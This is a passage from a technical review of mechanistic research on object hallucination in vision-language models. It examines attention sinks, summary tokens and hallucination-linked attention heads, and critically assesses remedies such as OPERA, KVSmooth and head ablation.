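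Average attention to the image can also be low even when the model briefly attends to the right places. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image rises in brief peaks during reasoning, and that these peaks fall on the relevant parts of the picture. *Remember-R1* (2026) describes a wrong chain of reasoning in which attention to the image fell more sharply towards the end than in a correct one. Its training method slows the decline, but it also rewards the model for mentioning annotated visual details and attending to the relevant regions, so a better score wouldn't show that sustained attention caused the improvement.

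### A test that would separate the explanations

Take a caption that is accurate so far and stops just before the model would write "microwave" in a kitchen without one. Keeping the text fixed rules out earlier false statements as the cause. Then change one thing at this single step. One could raise the weight on all image tokens in proportion, or block attention to the image altogether. One could also leave the image tokens alone and replace the hidden states of the earlier text tokens with states computed from the same words and a different kitchen picture. The explanations predict different effects on the probability of "microwave":

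| Explanation | Raise attention to the image | Block the image | Replace earlier text states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little attention to a clear image | Falls | Stays high | Little change |
| A patch that resembles a microwave | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Visual information already in earlier tokens | Little change | Little change | Follows the other picture |

Applying the same interventions to an object that is in the image, such as the fridge, would serve as a control. If a change removes both the hallucinated microwave and the fridge from the description, it only makes the model say less.

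Existing studies have run parts of this test. Osaka and colleagues kept the text fixed while they blocked the image and swapped its stored keys and values, but they used counting questions with no invented objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues studied invented objects, but they regenerated the whole caption after masking the image. Methods that amplify attention to the image come closest to the first column, but most of them amplify it at every step. The earlier text then changes along with the attention, and either change could be the reason the microwave disappeared from the caption.

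## What part do attention sinks and summary tokens play?

An attention sink is a token that draws very high attention although it carries little content of its own. Attention on a sink is not available for the image, so sinks could partly explain why the share of attention on the image falls over the course of a caption. Some researchers think sinks cause hallucinations directly.

In vision-language models, attention sinks appear at the first token of the input, among the image tokens, and in the text the model has already written, often at punctuation. Researchers call the sinks in this text "summary tokens" because they suspect these tokens gather information from earlier context that later tokens use.

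### How sinks arise

Softmax forces every attention head to assign all its weight at every step, even when nothing in the input is relevant to that head. Suppose a head copies information about animals, and neither the picture nor the text contains any. If the first token has a key that matches almost any query and a value vector a tenth as long as the others, the head can put 90 per cent of its weight there. If an ordinary token with full weight would add 1 to the output, the first token then adds at most 0.09 and all the others together at most 0.1, so the head is in effect switched off.

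Earlier work on language models, described in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), found roughly that the first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden states are the same whatever the image and the question.

Vision encoders have similar sinks, a few patches, mostly in uninformative background, that have unusually long vectors and draw heavy attention. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode* (2026) reports that the language model largely disregards these sinks, and that other image tokens become sinks after its second layer. Those other tokens are already almost identical across images when they enter the language model, with a similarity above 0.95, so their projected vectors seem to distinguish them before the language model processes them.

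Summary tokens fit this description less well. The first token attracts attention but passes on almost nothing, whereas a summary token is supposed to pass on a great deal. A full stop with a large attention weight could be doing either, with opposite consequences for the caption. Measuring the value vectors of full stops in captions would help show which.

### OPERA's account

The idea that summary tokens cause hallucination comes from *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They plotted attention between the tokens of generated captions and saw columns, where many successive tokens attended strongly to one earlier token. That token was often a full stop or a quotation mark, and hallucinations often started within the next ten tokens.

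In their explanation, a token such as a full stop gathers information from the preceding text in the model's early layers. In the deeper layers, the tokens that follow rely on this summary to predict the next word. The summary is a single vector that can't hold everything in the image and the text so far, so some visual detail is lost each time the model relies on one. The image tokens are at the start of the input, far from the current word, and later tokens increasingly draw on the nearby summaries instead. With little visual detail left, the model relies on its language prior and, for example, adds cars after a sentence that mentions a road.

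As evidence, Huang, Dong and colleagues split captions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and computed CHAIR for each piece. Pieces that came after more summary tokens had higher scores. But if summary tokens are mostly full stops, counting them is close to counting sentences, and hallucinations are more common late in captions anyway. They didn't compare pieces at the same position that had different numbers of summary tokens before them.

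### The penalty and the rollback

To reduce hallucination, OPERA modifies beam search, which generates text by keeping several candidates at each step (five here) and finally outputting the one with the best total score. OPERA lowers the score of any candidate whose recent tokens all attend to the same earlier token.

To measure this, it takes the last $k$ generated tokens and the weights $\omega_{i,c}$ that each token $i$ gives to each token $c$ among them, using the largest weight from any head and rescaling the results. It then multiplies the weights in each column and keeps the largest product:

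$$\phi = \max_{c} \prod_{i=c}^{t-1} \sigma\,\omega_{i,c}, \qquad p(x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[z - \alpha\,\phi\big]_{x_t}.$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits, $\sigma$ is 50 and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose a full stop and the four tokens after it each give the full stop a weight of 0.04. Multiplying by $\sigma$ turns each weight into 2, and the product is $2^5 = 32$. With weights of 0.01, the product is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. The score therefore grows quickly when several tokens in a row give a high weight to the same token, and is close to zero otherwise. The model processes the text with each candidate next token added, so each candidate gets its own penalty.

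The column becomes visible only after several tokens have followed the summary token, and by then every candidate text may contain the hallucination. OPERA can therefore also roll back. If the largest product has fallen on the same token at least 15 times in recent steps, OPERA returns to that token and chooses a different continuation. It does this at most five times at one place before going back one token further.

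The penalty depends only on attention to generated tokens. A candidate can avoid it by spreading its attention over more of its own text without attending more to the image, so a lower hallucination rate would not show that the model had gone back to using the image.

OPERA's results depend heavily on the model and on the decoding method it is compared with. With captions of up to 512 tokens, it cut the share of Shikra's captions that mention an absent object from 50.4 per cent under ordinary beam search to 36.2. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the share fell from 48.8 to 44.6 per cent, but greedy decoding gave 45.0. Other tests of the same model also found no advantage over greedy decoding. *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) reports 47.0 per cent for both methods. *KVSmooth* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.8 for greedy decoding and 44.2 for OPERA, and on InstructBLIP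 OPERA was 6.6 points worse than greedy decoding.

OPERA's results at different caption lengths also raise a doubt about the role of summary tokens. If these tokens do more damage as they accumulate, OPERA should help most in long captions. But for LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the share of captions with invented objects by about 24 per cent relative to beam search when captions could run to 64 tokens, and by only 9 per cent when they could run to 512. That measure exaggerates the difference, because a long caption with several invented objects still counts after one is removed. However, the share of object mentions that were invented also fell slightly more in the short captions.

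### Sinks or sentence ends?

Models start on something new after full stops and commas, and each new object is another chance to hallucinate. Errors would therefore cluster after punctuation even if no later token attended to it. Any measurement that links attention sinks to hallucination has to rule out this explanation.

Like OPERA, *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) claims that certain sink tokens dominate the prediction of later tokens, causing the model to neglect the image and the earlier text. A rise in errors after full stops would fit this claim and the simpler explanation equally well.

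In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) found that 88.4 per cent of hallucination errors on COCO and a second benchmark occurred within five tokens after a sink. However, they define a sink as any token on a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and" or "but", without measuring how much attention it receives. Real objects can also closely follow these tokens. If "The kitchen has an oven, a fridge and a microwave" appears in the middle of a caption, "oven" is the fifth word after the previous full stop, "fridge" is the second after the comma and "microwave" is the second after "and". All three count as close to a sink, even if only the microwave is invented. The 88.4 per cent figure therefore means little without the corresponding figure for real objects, which Shukla and Kira don't report.

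Their method, also called SAGE, adjusts attention at these tokens. It compares the image region that the sink token attends to with the region that most affected the scores of the nouns and adjectives just written, which it estimates from gradients. If the two regions overlap by more than half, it sharpens the attention on the image; otherwise it spreads the attention out. As a control, they made the same adjustment every ten tokens instead. For LLaVA-1.5, 39.4 per cent of captions then mentioned an absent object, compared with 21.3 per cent when they made it at sinks.

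This suggests that timing matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of sinks from that of sentence boundaries, because every token on the list marks a boundary. The two schedules may also differ in how often they intervene. The kitchen sentence has twelve tokens, counting punctuation, and three are on the list, so SAGE would intervene there every four tokens on average instead of every ten.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Devils in Middle Layers*, tried to measure how sink-like a token is as soon as the model writes it, using the entropy of the token's own attention. This entropy is high when the token spreads its attention thinly over all the earlier tokens. They argue that such a token's hidden state is close to an average of the earlier ones, so later tokens match it easily and it becomes a sink. They think this averaging also distorts the representation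 of the image, and that the distortion builds up as later tokens draw on it.

They support the link between entropy and later attention with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because all the numbers are positive. The researchers don't mention subtracting the averages first, and unless they did, the figure is weak evidence.

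They also tracked object logits through the captions of 200 images. The logits of real objects fell as the caption went on, while those of invented objects rose. Part of this follows from how they chose the objects, since an object that the model invents late in a caption is bound to have a high logit at that point. The logits of real objects that the caption never mentioned also fell, which the choice of objects doesn't explain. The ranking of invented objects rose with entropy. They describe this correlation as weak but later call the link causal, although they didn't test it by changing entropy.

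*KVSmooth* itself replaces the key and value that the model stores for each new token with a mixture of its own and the previous token's:

$$\hat K_t = (1-\lambda_t)K_t + \lambda_t K_{t-1}, \qquad \hat V_t = (1-\lambda_t)V_t + \lambda_t V_{t-1}.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda_t$ is higher for tokens whose entropy is high compared with that of the previous 15 tokens. The method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object from 41.8 to 18.2 per cent and raised the F1 score for objects from 77.5 to 79.2. Coverage on AMBER stayed at about 51 per cent, so the model did not avoid errors just by describing less.

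This is a large improvement, but the method is not specific to sinks. With the settings for LLaVA-1.5, $\lambda_t$ never falls below 0.7, so every token loses at least 70 per cent of its own key and value. Like the merging in *IKOD*, the method blurs everything the model has written, which may help for reasons unrelated to sinks. A constant $\lambda$ reduced the share only to 36.2 per cent, which suggests that stronger smoothing of high-entropy tokens matters. However, the researchers chose that constant for the best F1, so it may have been a weaker setting.

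None of these studies compares full stops that attract a lot of attention with those that attract little. Researchers could do this with existing captions by matching full stops at the same position and checking whether invented objects are more common after those that attract more attention. A stricter test would keep the text fixed and block attention from the next sentence to one full stop. If OPERA's account is right, the probability of an invented object should then fall, and the probability of a real one should hold steady or rise.

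### Sinks among the image tokens

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that certain image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 drew heavy attention whatever word the model was processing. The attention maps for "knife" and "cup" highlighted the same irrelevant places, mostly in the background. The hidden states of these tokens had extremely large values in two dimensions, the same two that are extreme in the first token. The researchers used these values to identify such tokens, or image sinks.

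Blocking the text from reading the image sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it sharply. The paper concludes that the attention on sinks is a surplus that the model could use elsewhere. Its method takes 60 per cent of the attention on image and text sinks and gives it to the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

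The method edits only heads that attend to the image and put enough of that attention on non-sink image tokens. Applying it to every head left the model unable to produce answers, so some heads need the attention they put on sinks. Editing only the selected heads reduced hallucination slightly. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object fell from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent, and the model's POPE accuracy rose from 84.8 to 85.9 per cent. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of such captions fell from 30.5 to 30.1 per cent.

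Zhang, Martin and colleagues suggest why the gains might be small. They studied ten newer models on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large pictures. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of attention and lay outside the object the question was about. Seven models had substantial sinks. In all seven, the sinks differed from other image tokens in that their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the model's text sink, after subtracting the average image key.

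They then gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens absorbed 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9 per cent for a random key. When they removed the shared direction from real sinks, the sinks' attention went back to the text sink, and attention on the object in question did not change. Accuracy changed by at most three points. In these models, then, image sinks were not taking attention away from the relevant part of the picture. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times but still didn't improve accuracy.

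Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and in the V\* prompts the text sink is too far back for them to reach. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and removing them changes the model's output.

Whether image sinks appear seems to depend on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2 per cent of the attention on the image in the first and 24 per cent in the second. In Qwen3-VL-8B they received 66 per cent at the layer where they were strongest. If a word in that layer put 30 per cent of its attention on the image, only about 10 per cent would be on parts of the image that are not sinks. Studies that relate hallucination to total attention on the image, without removing sinks, may therefore be measuring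 mostly attention that has no effect on the output.

Zhang, Quan and colleagues link denser image sinks to fewer hallucinations, which appears to contradict all this, but the disagreement is largely about the word "sink". They count an image token as a sink if its average attention exceeds 0.0015, which is less than the 0.0017 each token would get if attention were split evenly over 576 image tokens. A head has dense sinks if more than 15 per cent of the image tokens pass this test. Their dense sinks are therefore attention spread over much of the picture, close to the opposite of what Kang and colleagues describe.

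They found these heads mainly in the first two layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images, more of the heads in those layers were dense when the model wrote a correct token than when it wrote a hallucinated one. A token's position in the caption may again explain some of this, since each image token tends to get less attention as the text grows and fewer would then pass a fixed threshold.

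Their remedy finds the densest head in the second layer and copies its attention pattern to every other head there. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 47.0 to 36.4 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 76.6 to 74.9 per cent, and the POPE score stayed at 85.7. Copying what appears to be a randomly chosen head lowered the share of captions with an absent object to 42.8 per cent, so about 4 of the 10.6 points may not depend on dense sinks.

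### Changing what the first token carries

The first token allows a cleaner test of whether sinks cause harm by drawing attention to something uninformative. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt, including the image, at one layer and changed nothing else. Its hidden state then varied enough between inputs to identify which of 500 inputs it came from 68 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B.

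It also drew less attention. In the Gemma-3 models, most of the freed attention went to the image, and in Qwen3-VL almost all of it went to the question and instructions. Accuracy rose on reasoning benchmarks, but on POPE it changed by −0.4 to +1.2 points across four models, compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, still did better when it answered directly without reasoning. Zhu and colleagues did not test long captions, where OPERA's account predicts the most harm.

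The same team examined the sink's key in *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026). Copying the first token's key to another token made that token attract attention, while copying its value had almost no effect. They also showed that editing the sink alone has limited effect because the sink's score doesn't change the ratio between the attention on two other tokens $i$ and $j$. That ratio is $a_j/a_i = e^{z_j - z_i}$, where $z$ is now the score before softmax. Weakening the sink therefore raises the attention on misleading patches and the right one by the same factor.

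To change the balance between the other tokens, their method shrinks the part of every key that lies along the sink's direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

$$k'_j = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u.$$

The fraction $\beta$ comes from a validation set. Tokens whose keys align with $u$ to different degrees change by different amounts, so their ranking can change. On POPE, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (+0.2) and Gemma-3-4B (−0.1). Gains on questions about spatial relations were larger, up to 10.8 points. LLaVA-OneVision started at only 61.2 per cent on POPE. The scoring counted unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong, so some of its gain may come from giving clear answers more often.

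## Which attention heads support or undermine visual grounding?

Researchers have disabled attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and observed how its output changes, to try to find which of its 1,024 heads lead it to describe objects that are not in the image.

### Scoring a head

Suppose the model writes "microwave" in a caption for a kitchen that has none. To see how much one head contributed, a researcher can ablate it, run the model on the same image and the same text so far, and check how far the probability of "microwave" falls. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, a different team from the one behind *IKOD*, average this drop over all invented words:

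$$I_h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t:\; y_t \text{ invented}} \Big[P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - P_{\setminus h}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at step $t$, $v$ the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the text so far and $m$ the number of invented words. $P_{\setminus h}$ is the probability when the output of head $h$ is set to zero. The head's score is the average for invented words minus the same average for real objects. If removing a head lowers the probability of the invented "microwave" from 0.60 to 0.55 and that of the real "fridge" from 0.80 to 0.79, the head scores 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Many heads help to write any object word, and ranking heads by invented words alone worked poorly.

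The subtraction does not make the two kinds of word fully comparable, because probabilities change most when the model is unsure. If a head adds 0.2 to the logits of two words, removing it lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.94, but a probability of 0.50 to 0.45. When the real word is the more confident one, the head scores about 0.04 even though it helped both words equally. Invented words also tend to come later in the caption, when there is more text for a head to attend to. Scoring heads by logits and comparing words at the same position would deal with both problems.

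Ablation tests whether the model needs a head. Activation patching tests whether restoring or swapping a head's output is enough to change the answer.

### Heads that attend mostly to text

Yang and colleagues scored LLaVA-1.5-7B on captions for 1,500 COCO training images. On average, removing all the heads in a layer lowered the probability of invented words about 3.5 times as much as removing a feed-forward block. This result is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' view that feed-forward blocks add the prior.

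The 20 highest-scoring heads, which the researchers call hallucination heads, are mostly in the middle and deep layers, as are the 20 lowest-scoring heads. But the hallucination heads gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the lowest-scoring heads. These figures exclude the system prompt, the fixed text at the start of the input, because it often acts as an attention sink.

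The researchers suggest that hallucination heads inherit their behaviour from Vicuna, the text-only language model inside LLaVA-1.5. The top hallucination head's attention patterns over the caption in LLaVA and Vicuna had a cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the top head of the other group. When the team repeated LLaVA's instruction training, the top three hallucination heads also changed more slowly.

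Reducing these heads' attention to text lowered hallucination more than doing the same to random heads. Increasing these heads' attention to the image had no effect, so they more likely cause hallucination through what they copy from the text than by attending too little to the image.

The resulting remedy, called adaptive deactivation, sets a hallucination head's attention to text to zero whenever it exceeds a threshold. On 500 COCO validation images, it lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 51.8 to 29.6 per cent. MiniGPT-4's share fell less, from 40.6 to 35.2 per cent. On Nocaps, which includes objects outside COCO's categories, LLaVA's share fell from 43.2 to 35.6 per cent. The heads were chosen using training images, so these reductions can't be explained by selecting heads on the test data.

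In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search and found a similar pattern. Removing some heads made invented words much less likely, and those heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for heads whose removal made little difference.

Their remedy acts on 20 heads in each model. When one of these heads attends too much to text, the method multiplies its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. It also evens out the attention pattern. With captions of up to 256 tokens, LLaVA-1.5's share of captions with an absent object fell from 51.8 to 28.8 per cent and MiniGPT-4's from 43.0 to 21.3. Reweighting alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's share to 32.1 per cent and evening out alone lowered it to 48.6, so most of the gain came from reweighting. But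 because the method changes text and image weights together, the result doesn't show whether reducing the text weights or raising the image weights mattered.

The two teams report conflicting side effects of adaptive deactivation. On MM-Vet, a test of general skills such as reading text in images and spatial reasoning, Yang and colleagues report that it raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 31.4 to 34.3. When Sun and colleagues tested the method, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5. The starting scores also differ, so the two set-ups were not the same. It remains unclear whether silencing these heads reduces the model's general ability.

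### Heads that lose the image at particular words

Jiang and colleagues, in *Devils in Middle Layers*, linked invented objects to low visual attention in LLaVA's middle layers. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for individual heads with this pattern. On 200 COCO images, they ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads by how much less they attended to the image at invented objects than at real ones. They then ablated heads one at a time, including some with low ranks, and kept the 32 whose ablation most changed the probability of invented words. These heads are in 19 of the model's 32 layers. The ablation tests measured only invented words, so some of these heads may just help to write object words in general.

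They trained only these heads, using a LoRA adapter (a small add-on to the weights), to prefer a human caption to the model's own hallucinated one. While the model writes, a controller also lowers the logits of object words whenever the 32 heads give the image less than 8 per cent of their attention on average. It subtracts at most 0.8, which would lower a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.31.

On 400 other images, the combined method cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 37.0 to 23.0 per cent. Captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78 to 70 per cent. This is partly because training on COCO's short human captions also taught the model to be brief.

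The best evidence in the study is a control in which random heads from the same layers were trained instead. On 200 images, 40.0 per cent of captions mentioned an absent object after this training, about the same as with no training, compared with 10.0 per cent after training the selected heads. The choice of heads clearly matters, but what the selected heads control is less clear. Hallucination would also fall if training them mainly made the model stop earlier.

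Sandhu and colleagues argue that shorter captions can't be the whole explanation, because the gain persists under limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. But something other than the limit seems to have changed between the 80- and 128-token runs, which casts doubt on this comparison. With greedy decoding, a caption cut off at 80 tokens is the beginning of the same caption cut off at 128, so raising the limit can add invented objects but can't remove any. Yet the share of captions with an absent object fell from 23.0 per cent at 80 tokens to 21.5 per cent at 128, while captions grew from 30 words to 44.

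They also tested SPIN, a 2025 method by Sarkar and colleagues that, at every generation step, suppresses the heads that attend little to the image. The share of captions with an absent object rose from 28.0 to 30.3 per cent at 64 tokens and fell from 51.3 to 47.5 per cent at 128, but the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. Low attention to the image is a weak reason to suppress a head, since the head may ignore the image because it handles grammar.

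Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5. Total attention to the image was similar in both groups, but some heads attended more to the system prompt in the hallucinated outputs. A score combining this signal across heads separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.82 at the latest token and 0.76 when averaged over the last 32 text tokens. Yu, Chen and colleagues conclude that hallucination happens at decisive steps, when certain heads stop using the image and rely on language priors instead.

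The system prompt includes the first token, an attention sink, so a head that attends heavily to the prompt may just be idle rather than adding a prior. The researchers also chose each head's weight in the score using the same 2,000 outputs, so 0.82 is probably too high.

Fox, a method for reducing these errors, ranks heads by multiplying their attention to the system prompt by how widely they spread their attention within the image. It suppresses the top 45 per cent of heads in each of layers 2 to 13, about 180 heads in LLaVA-1.5, by subtracting the same large number from all of a head's attention scores. In exact arithmetic this would change nothing, since softmax depends only on differences between scores, but on a computer rounding removes the small differences and makes attention more even. An even spread would put most of the weight on the 576 image tokens, so the method may work partly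 by making these heads attend more to the image.

Fox then multiplies the altered run's logits by up to two and adds them to the original ones. If the two runs agree, this can triple every logit, which would raise a word with a 70 per cent probability against one rival to about 93 per cent. As with NoLan, the baseline draws words at random, which may explain some of the gain. With Fox, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object fell from 57.6 to 46.4 per cent, but other studies got between about 42 and 52 per cent with greedy decoding alone. Yu and colleagues do report that Fox beats two other methods under greedy decoding, and that choosing heads by their score works better on POPE than choosing them at random.

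*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes VisFlow, a remedy whose head-level part also targets excessive attention to the system prompt and nearby text.

### Heads that copy a false number from the prompt

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied errors that start in the user's prompt. They asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three, using only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly. The models usually gave the true number when there were up to four objects, but with more objects they repeated the false number in as many as 80 to 90 per cent of cases.

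The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all tokens, one head at a time, and recorded how often the model switched to the true number. The best single head corrected between 31 and 49 per cent of the errors, depending on the model. They then removed several of the best heads together:

| Model | Heads removed | Repeats the false number, before | After | After removing random heads | Gives the true number, before | After |
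|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% | 3.2% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% | 10.2% | 58.3% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Copying fell by more than 40 percentage points in all three models, and accuracy on the direct counting question either hardly changed or improved. In Qwen2-VL, removing the top three heads corrected 67 per cent of errors, but removing the top ten corrected only 3 per cent, because it began to disrupt the model's writing.

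The researchers appear to have chosen the heads and measured the gains on the same pictures, which would inflate the results. But removing the same heads also helped on a different task, in which the prompt gave the wrong colour, such as purple for a yellow banana. The share of answers that repeated the wrong colour fell from 99 to 5 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 in Janus-Pro.

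Many of these heads are in the first layer of the language model, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. The two models have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. This is good evidence that the copying heads come from the language model.

Their attention patterns are less informative. LLaVA-OneVision's top head mostly attends to nearby text, but Janus-Pro's attends almost entirely to the image. A search for heads that favour text would have missed Janus-Pro's top head.

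It is also unclear whether removing a first-layer head stops the model from copying the number in the prompt or just makes that number hard for the model to read, leaving the picture as the only source. The researchers checked that the models could still repeat a sentence from the prompt, but that sentence contained no number.

Removing the heads that copy false claims changed POPE accuracy by at most one point. POPE's questions don't claim that an object is present, so these heads may have little to do with the objects a model invents by itself.

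### Heads that answer from memory

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested five models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The models correctly said blue when asked the colour of the strawberry in the picture. But they often still said blue when asked what colour strawberries usually are, and answered this kind of question correctly only 18 to 56 per cent of the time.

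In cases where a model had answered both questions correctly, the researchers swapped the outputs of individual heads between the two runs. A small group of heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had most of the effect. Removing them changed most of the answers from memory but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture. The researchers conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need specific heads to answer from memory.

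The procedure recovered 66 of the original 74 heads across the five models when it was run on pictures that were odd in other ways, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples. Removing the heads changed 38 to 59 per cent of the answers that the models gave from memory.

These heads are a plausible cause when a caption mentions a microwave that isn't there. However, the researchers found them with a prompt that asks for general knowledge, which a caption request doesn't do. Some of the heads may respond mainly to the word "usually" in that prompt. But when the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture, they found a strongly overlapping set of heads.

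In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), researchers blocked attention to the image in heads that settle similar conflicts. Accuracy on POPE did not change in either of the two models tested, although removing the image reduced it to 50 per cent. Either these heads are not involved in answering ordinary questions about objects, or other heads can do the same work.

### Whole layers that ground or mislead

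*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* examines larger units than single heads, either all the heads in a layer or a feed-forward block. For each of 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, the researchers added noise to the image tokens until the model was guessing. They then restored one unit's normal output and measured how far this moved the logits towards the right answer.

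They labelled a component as grounding if this effect was larger on questions the model had answered correctly, and as part of the hallucination pathway if the effect was larger on questions the model had answered wrongly. Each model had between 26 and 48 such components. The hallucination pathway had 6 components in InternVL3-8B and 30 in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

The researchers then tested the labels on other questions. Weakening the hallucination components reduced false "yes" answers in all five models, but weakening random components did not. Fully removing the grounding components reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent in every model.

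The benefit varies a lot between models. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the rate of false "yes" answers fell by 14 percentage points. In LLaVA-1.6, it fell from 5.0 to 3.0 per cent, which the paper reports as a 40 per cent reduction. If half of the 400 test questions were about absent objects, the drop in LLaVA-1.6 amounts to four answers.

The small loss of accuracy, at most two points, is also less reassuring than it seems. On a balanced test, a 14-point drop in the rate of false "yes" answers should raise accuracy by 7 points if the model still recognises everything it did before. If accuracy rises by less, the model must also be answering "no" about more objects that are in the image.

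On average, restoring a whole pathway at once had only 32 per cent of the summed effect of restoring its components separately. If three components each restore one unit of the signal alone, but all three together restore only one unit, they carry the same information, so the model can lose one without much harm. This fits the finding that halving the output of all the grounding components in the InternVL3 models did not lower accuracy.

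When the model had answered wrongly, restoring a grounding component's output tended to push it towards the wrong answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the language prior has taken over the grounding components. But the experiment's design partly explains the result. The restored outputs come from a run that ended in the wrong answer, so any component that carries the model's decision would push towards that answer, even if the decision came from a badly encoded image patch rather than the language prior.

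### Do the studies find the same heads?

| Study | What the heads affect | How many | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Invented objects in captions | 20 of 1,024 | Middle and deep layers |
| Sun and colleagues | Invented objects in captions | 20 per model | Middle and upper layers |
| Sandhu and colleagues | Invented objects in captions | 32 of 1,024 | 19 different layers |
| Yu and colleagues | Captions and yes/no answers | About 180 of 1,024 | Layers 2–13 |
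| Rudman and colleagues | Copying from the prompt | 3 or 10 | First layer to middle layers |
| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* | Answers from memory | 2.5–4.8% | Mostly second half |
| *Dual-Pathway Circuits* | False "yes" answers | 6–30 layer components | Early layers and both ends of the network |

The heads are clearly at different depths, partly because the tasks differ. A model has to carry a number in the prompt forward from the start, but it can choose "red" or "blue" just before it answers. The difference also comes partly from where the researchers looked. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* changed heads only at the last token, so it could not detect heads that act earlier in the input. Yu and colleagues intervened in layers 2 to 13 because this worked best, although their measure of spread within the image separated the two groups of outputs better in deeper layers.

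The first three studies in the table all ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions. Comparing their lists would be a simple test of whether the methods identify the same heads. If the choices were random, a list of 20 heads and a list of 32 would share 0.6 heads on average, so even four or five shared heads would be evidence of agreement beyond chance.

The heads behind answers from memory also work differently across models. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they shift about a fifth of their attention from the image to the text when the question asks for general knowledge. In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the image but extract different information from it. A remedy that rebalances attention could therefore work in the first two models and fail in PaliGemma. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* finds a similar broad layout in all five models it tests, but the detailed patterns across layers hardly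 match, even between the two sizes of InternVL3.

The small share of heads selected in these studies is weak evidence that a few heads matter, because it depends on the selection rule. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* selects heads more than two standard deviations from the average. About 4.6 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie that far out, so a result of 2.5 to 4.8 per cent is close to what the cut-off would produce anyway. Yang and colleagues chose the top 20. Comparisons with random heads are better evidence.

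Ablating heads one at a time may also miss those that have a backup. Suppose two heads both make "microwave" more likely after "oven", and either one is enough to cause the error. Removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero, although removing both would prevent the error. Removing larger groups would find more of these heads, but it also does more damage. In LLaVA-1.6, weakening all 30 hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the researchers weakened only the strongest 10.

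Components that matter for one kind of error may not matter for another. The components that *Dual-Pathway Circuits* identified using questions about objects also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36 to 47 per cent in three of the five models. They reduced errors about attributes such as colour in only two models, by 17 and 23 per cent.

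## Does one invented object make the next more likely?

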